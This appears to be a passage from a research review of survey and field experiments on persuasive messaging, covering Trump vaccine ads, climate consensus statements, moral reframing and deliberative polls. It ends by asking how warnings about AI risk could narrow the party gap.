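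The only large trial that measured behavior was an October 2021 YouTube advertising campaign, reported in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers edited news clips of Trump supporting the COVID-19 vaccine into a 27-second advertisement. They spent just under $100,000 to show it 11.6 million times in 1,014 randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. First doses rose by an estimated 103 in the average county that got the advertisement, or about 104,000 in all. That would be roughly one vaccination per dollar, far cheaper than the lotteries and cash payments that governments tried.

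But the true effect could easily have been zero, since the 95% range for the average county runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations to about 260 more. The estimate also implies that the campaign persuaded about one in 58 of the 6 million people it reached, which seems high for an advertisement that only 12% of viewers watched to the end. The effect seemed weaker in the most pro-Trump counties. Larsen and colleagues suggest that social pressure against the vaccine was stronger there, and note that some crowds booed Trump when he recommended it.

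Any real effect would probably have narrowed the party gap, because 91% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans had been vaccinated by then. But the trial had no comparison advertisement without Trump, so it can't show that the messenger mattered.

### Facts, consensus and advance warnings

Plain information has worked more reliably than surprising endorsements. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues surveyed about 31,000 Americans on who should wear masks indoors. Mentioning that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended masks only for the unvaccinated raised support for that rule from 24% to 30%. Facts about a coming winter surge and the benefits of boosters raised vaccinated people's interest in getting a booster by more than 8 points. In both cases, Democrats and Republicans moved by about the same amount.

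Some of the other facts the researchers tested had little effect on anyone. In two of the five information experiments, they also could not rule out a 10-point difference between the parties' responses. So the claim that facts move both parties equally is only approximate, although ten experiments with 85,191 respondents in total make it more credible than most findings in this field.

Climate messages show the same pattern with smaller effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little by party.

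An even larger experiment, by Vlasceanu and colleagues, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most effective intervention for belief in climate change raised it by 2.3 percentage points. Writing a letter to a child of the future raised policy support by 2.6 points, more than any other intervention. A separate analysis of data from 60 of the countries found three interventions that worked on both liberals and conservatives.

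Statements of scientific consensus come closest to narrowing the party gap. The Yale Daily News described research suggesting that the Americans least concerned about climate change may respond most to learning that scientists agree about it. Većkalov and colleagues tested such statements on 10,527 people in 27 countries and found that they worked better on people with right-leaning views. The statements corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, but changed their own belief or worry by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too little to close much of a party gap.

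Opponents can also undo the effect. In a 2017 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, a consensus statement added about 20 points to people's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree. When people also read a misleading petition that disputed the consensus, the gain disappeared. Warning people beforehand that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about 6 points of the gain, and explaining in detail what was wrong with the petition preserved about 13.

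Bolsen and Druckman found something similar for carbon nanotubes and fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Claims that politics had contaminated the science eliminated the effect of a consensus statement. Warning people in advance to expect such claims restored much of the effect, and worked better than correcting the claims afterward. But they measured support for the technologies, so the study provides little evidence about party gaps.

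A warning of this kind would be harder to write about AI risk. Experts agree far less about AI risk than about climate change, so an accurate consensus statement could make only a modest claim, such as that most surveyed researchers want more work on safety. And after September 2026, a warning that politicians may call the next incident a hoax would sound to many Republicans like an attack on Trump.

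### Appeals to conservative values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to its opponents' values. The best-known example is an experiment in Feinberg and Willer's *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). They suspected that environmental campaigns put conservatives off by talking mostly about harm, so they tried an appeal to purity, with pictures such as a person drinking contaminated water and a forest covered in garbage. A control group read about the history of neckties. The Society Pages reports that conservatives who saw the purity material supported environmental laws as much as liberals did, while the harm message made no difference to liberals or conservatives.

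That result would be the best in this field if it were dependable, because it closed the gap by raising conservatives' support without lowering liberals'. But attempts to repeat it have mostly been disappointing. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* tested appeals to purity, loyalty and authority on 705 American adults, with the analysis planned in advance. None of them narrowed the divide more than an ordinary environmental message. A well-known study of patriotic appeals also failed to replicate in 2026, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. In *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes*, the purity appeal worked on conservatives, but the sample came from a more collectivist culture.

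The 2026 climate megastudy is also evidence against reframing, because messages designed for one side did not work better on that side. Matthew Feinberg, a proponent of reframing, co-wrote the study, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of hostile critics.

### Advertising to Republicans

Goldberg and colleagues tested trusted messengers in a field experiment in the summer of 2019. For a month, they showed online videos about climate change in randomly chosen zip codes of two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical scientist and the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis. They then surveyed 1,600 residents, half of them in areas that had received the videos. The Journalist's Resource reports the results for both parties, which lets readers calculate the gap between them.

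| Belief | Group | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | No videos | 87% | 33% | 54 |
| Global warming is real | Videos | 93% | 40% | 53 |
| Humans cause it | No videos | 76% | 19% | 57 |
| Humans cause it | Videos | 85% | 29% | 56 |

The party gap hardly changed, because the videos moved Democrats nearly as far as Republicans, although they were not designed for Democrats. The campaign may still have been a success with Republicans, as is often claimed. The trial had only 540 Republicans and 418 Democrats, so chance alone could move the measured change in the gap by about 10 points in either direction. Nobody checked how long the effects lasted.

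A reanalysis by Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, claimed that the videos backfired badly on some people. They trained a computer model to predict who would react badly. Among the tenth of people predicted to react worst, belief in warming was 45 points lower with the videos than without them. These people tended to be white and middle-aged.

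That figure is probably far too large. The researchers randomly sampled people with replacement before splitting each dataset into training and test sets. About 55% of the people in each test set were therefore also in the training set, so the model could partly memorize their answers. In a simpler analysis by Harinen and colleagues, white respondents moved by only about −1 point.

### Does less dislike lead to less disagreement?

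Researchers have become good at briefly reducing affective polarization, or dislike of the other party. In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a 2024 megastudy of about 32,000 Americans, 23 of 25 short interventions reduced it. The best one reduced it by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. It was a beer commercial in which pairs of strangers build a bar together, find out that they disagree about politics, and stay for a drink.

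People might be more open to their opponents' warnings if they liked those opponents more, and Druckman and colleagues found some support for this during the pandemic. Americans who had most disliked the other party before the pandemic were later the most divided by party over how to respond to it, although less so in places with severe outbreaks. In the seven-country experiment by Flores and colleagues, people also supported a plan more if they liked whoever proposed it.

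Both findings are correlations, and the experiments mostly contradict them. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood made people feel warmer toward the other party and then measured their political views. Participants were no less likely to adopt their own party's positions, and their perceptions of objective conditions in the country did not change. Strong partisans probably both dislike the other side and follow their own leaders, so they keep following those leaders even when they dislike the other side less.

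Reductions in partisan dislike are also short-lived. When Santoro and Broockman had Democrats and Republicans talk by video about what a perfect day would be like, participants' dislike of the other party fell sharply, but the effect was no longer detectable three months later. There is little evidence that reducing dislike would bring the parties closer on AI.

### Deliberation

Longer discussions about the issues themselves have changed views more. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 523 registered voters from across the country together near Dallas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefings, discussed five subjects in small mixed groups and questioned experts and politicians. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys but did not attend.

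Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Members of each party also came to dislike the other party less. In a second event, held in 2021, 962 people discussed climate and energy online. Republicans became more willing to act on climate change, and Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear plants.

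These are the largest changes in any of the research on party division, and they came from real arguments instead of a slogan. But people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually open to persuasion. Organizers also chose the briefings and moderated the talks, which no election campaign would do. A follow-up found that the 2019 participants still voted differently from the control group a year later, apparently because they had become more interested in politics. That doesn't show that the Democrats and Republicans among them still agreed on the issues.

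Deliberation also can't reach most voters. A 500-person event in every congressional district would involve about 217,500 Americans, less than 0.1% of the population. A more realistic use of deliberation is to show nervous politicians what their voters would accept after hearing both sides.

### Why effects shrink outside surveys

A survey makes people read a message and asks for their opinion a minute later. In an election campaign, many never see the message, others ignore it, and those who take it in partly forget it. The effect on the public is then roughly

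F = E × r × a × p

where E is the effect in a survey, r is the share of people the message reaches, a is the share of those who pay attention, and p is the part of the effect that lasts until it matters. If E is 6 points, r is 40%, a is 30% and p is 50%, then F is only about 0.4 points. Repeating the message can raise all three shares, but that costs money.

Forgetting alone can halve an effect within ten days, as it did in Coppock and colleagues' study of newspaper opinion pieces. The Fox viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN also went back to watching Fox and to their old views.

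Published effects are often too large because journals are more likely to publish striking results. DellaVigna and Linos studied nudges, which are small changes in how an organization presents a choice. They compared published academic trials with all the trials that two American organizations had run for government agencies. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the organizations' trials. Before their megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues ran five replications with 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that three well-known strategies for persuading people about climate change worked.

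Changing what people say is also easier than changing what they do. None of the ten messages in that megastudy increased donations to environmental causes. In the 63-country experiment, none of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several led them to do less.

Finally, surveys usually test messages without any opposition. A campaign about AI safety would have to compete with a president who calls the danger a hoax and with super PACs that spend tens of millions of dollars. A 3-point effect in a survey could easily disappear under those conditions.

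### Tests on AI

The most detailed public test of AI risk messages took place in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face breach. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst overall. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

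The ranking shows which messages people preferred, not whether any of them changed people's minds or led them to act, so a message's rank may not reflect how persuasive it is. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to mobilize the public and did not try to measure the party gap. They argue that extinction is too abstract to move people who have never experienced anything like it. This argument was more plausible before the breach, so the experiment needs repeating.

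Their favorite themes differ in how likely they are to divide the parties. Child safety already has support from both parties, but job losses could be more divisive because Democrats worry about them more than Republicans do.

Deliberations on AI have had encouraging results but provide little evidence about party division. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave American voters a briefing on several proposed AI rules, with arguments for and against each. Large majorities in both parties then supported mandatory tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people, but the parties may have agreed just as much beforehand. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University organized online discussions among 1,545 people in four countries, but the subject was how chatbots should behave, which is very different from rogue agents.

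No published trial seems to have measured whether a message or messenger narrows the party gap on AI risk, either in a survey or in the field. Researchers also haven't followed people for weeks after they heard a warning about AI, or shown them the warning alongside a reply calling it a hoax.

To measure a change in the party gap to within 5 points, such a trial would need about 1,500 Democrats and 1,500 Republicans who saw the message, and the same number of each who did not. That is roughly 6,000 people for a single message, nearly six times as many as took part in the 2025 test.
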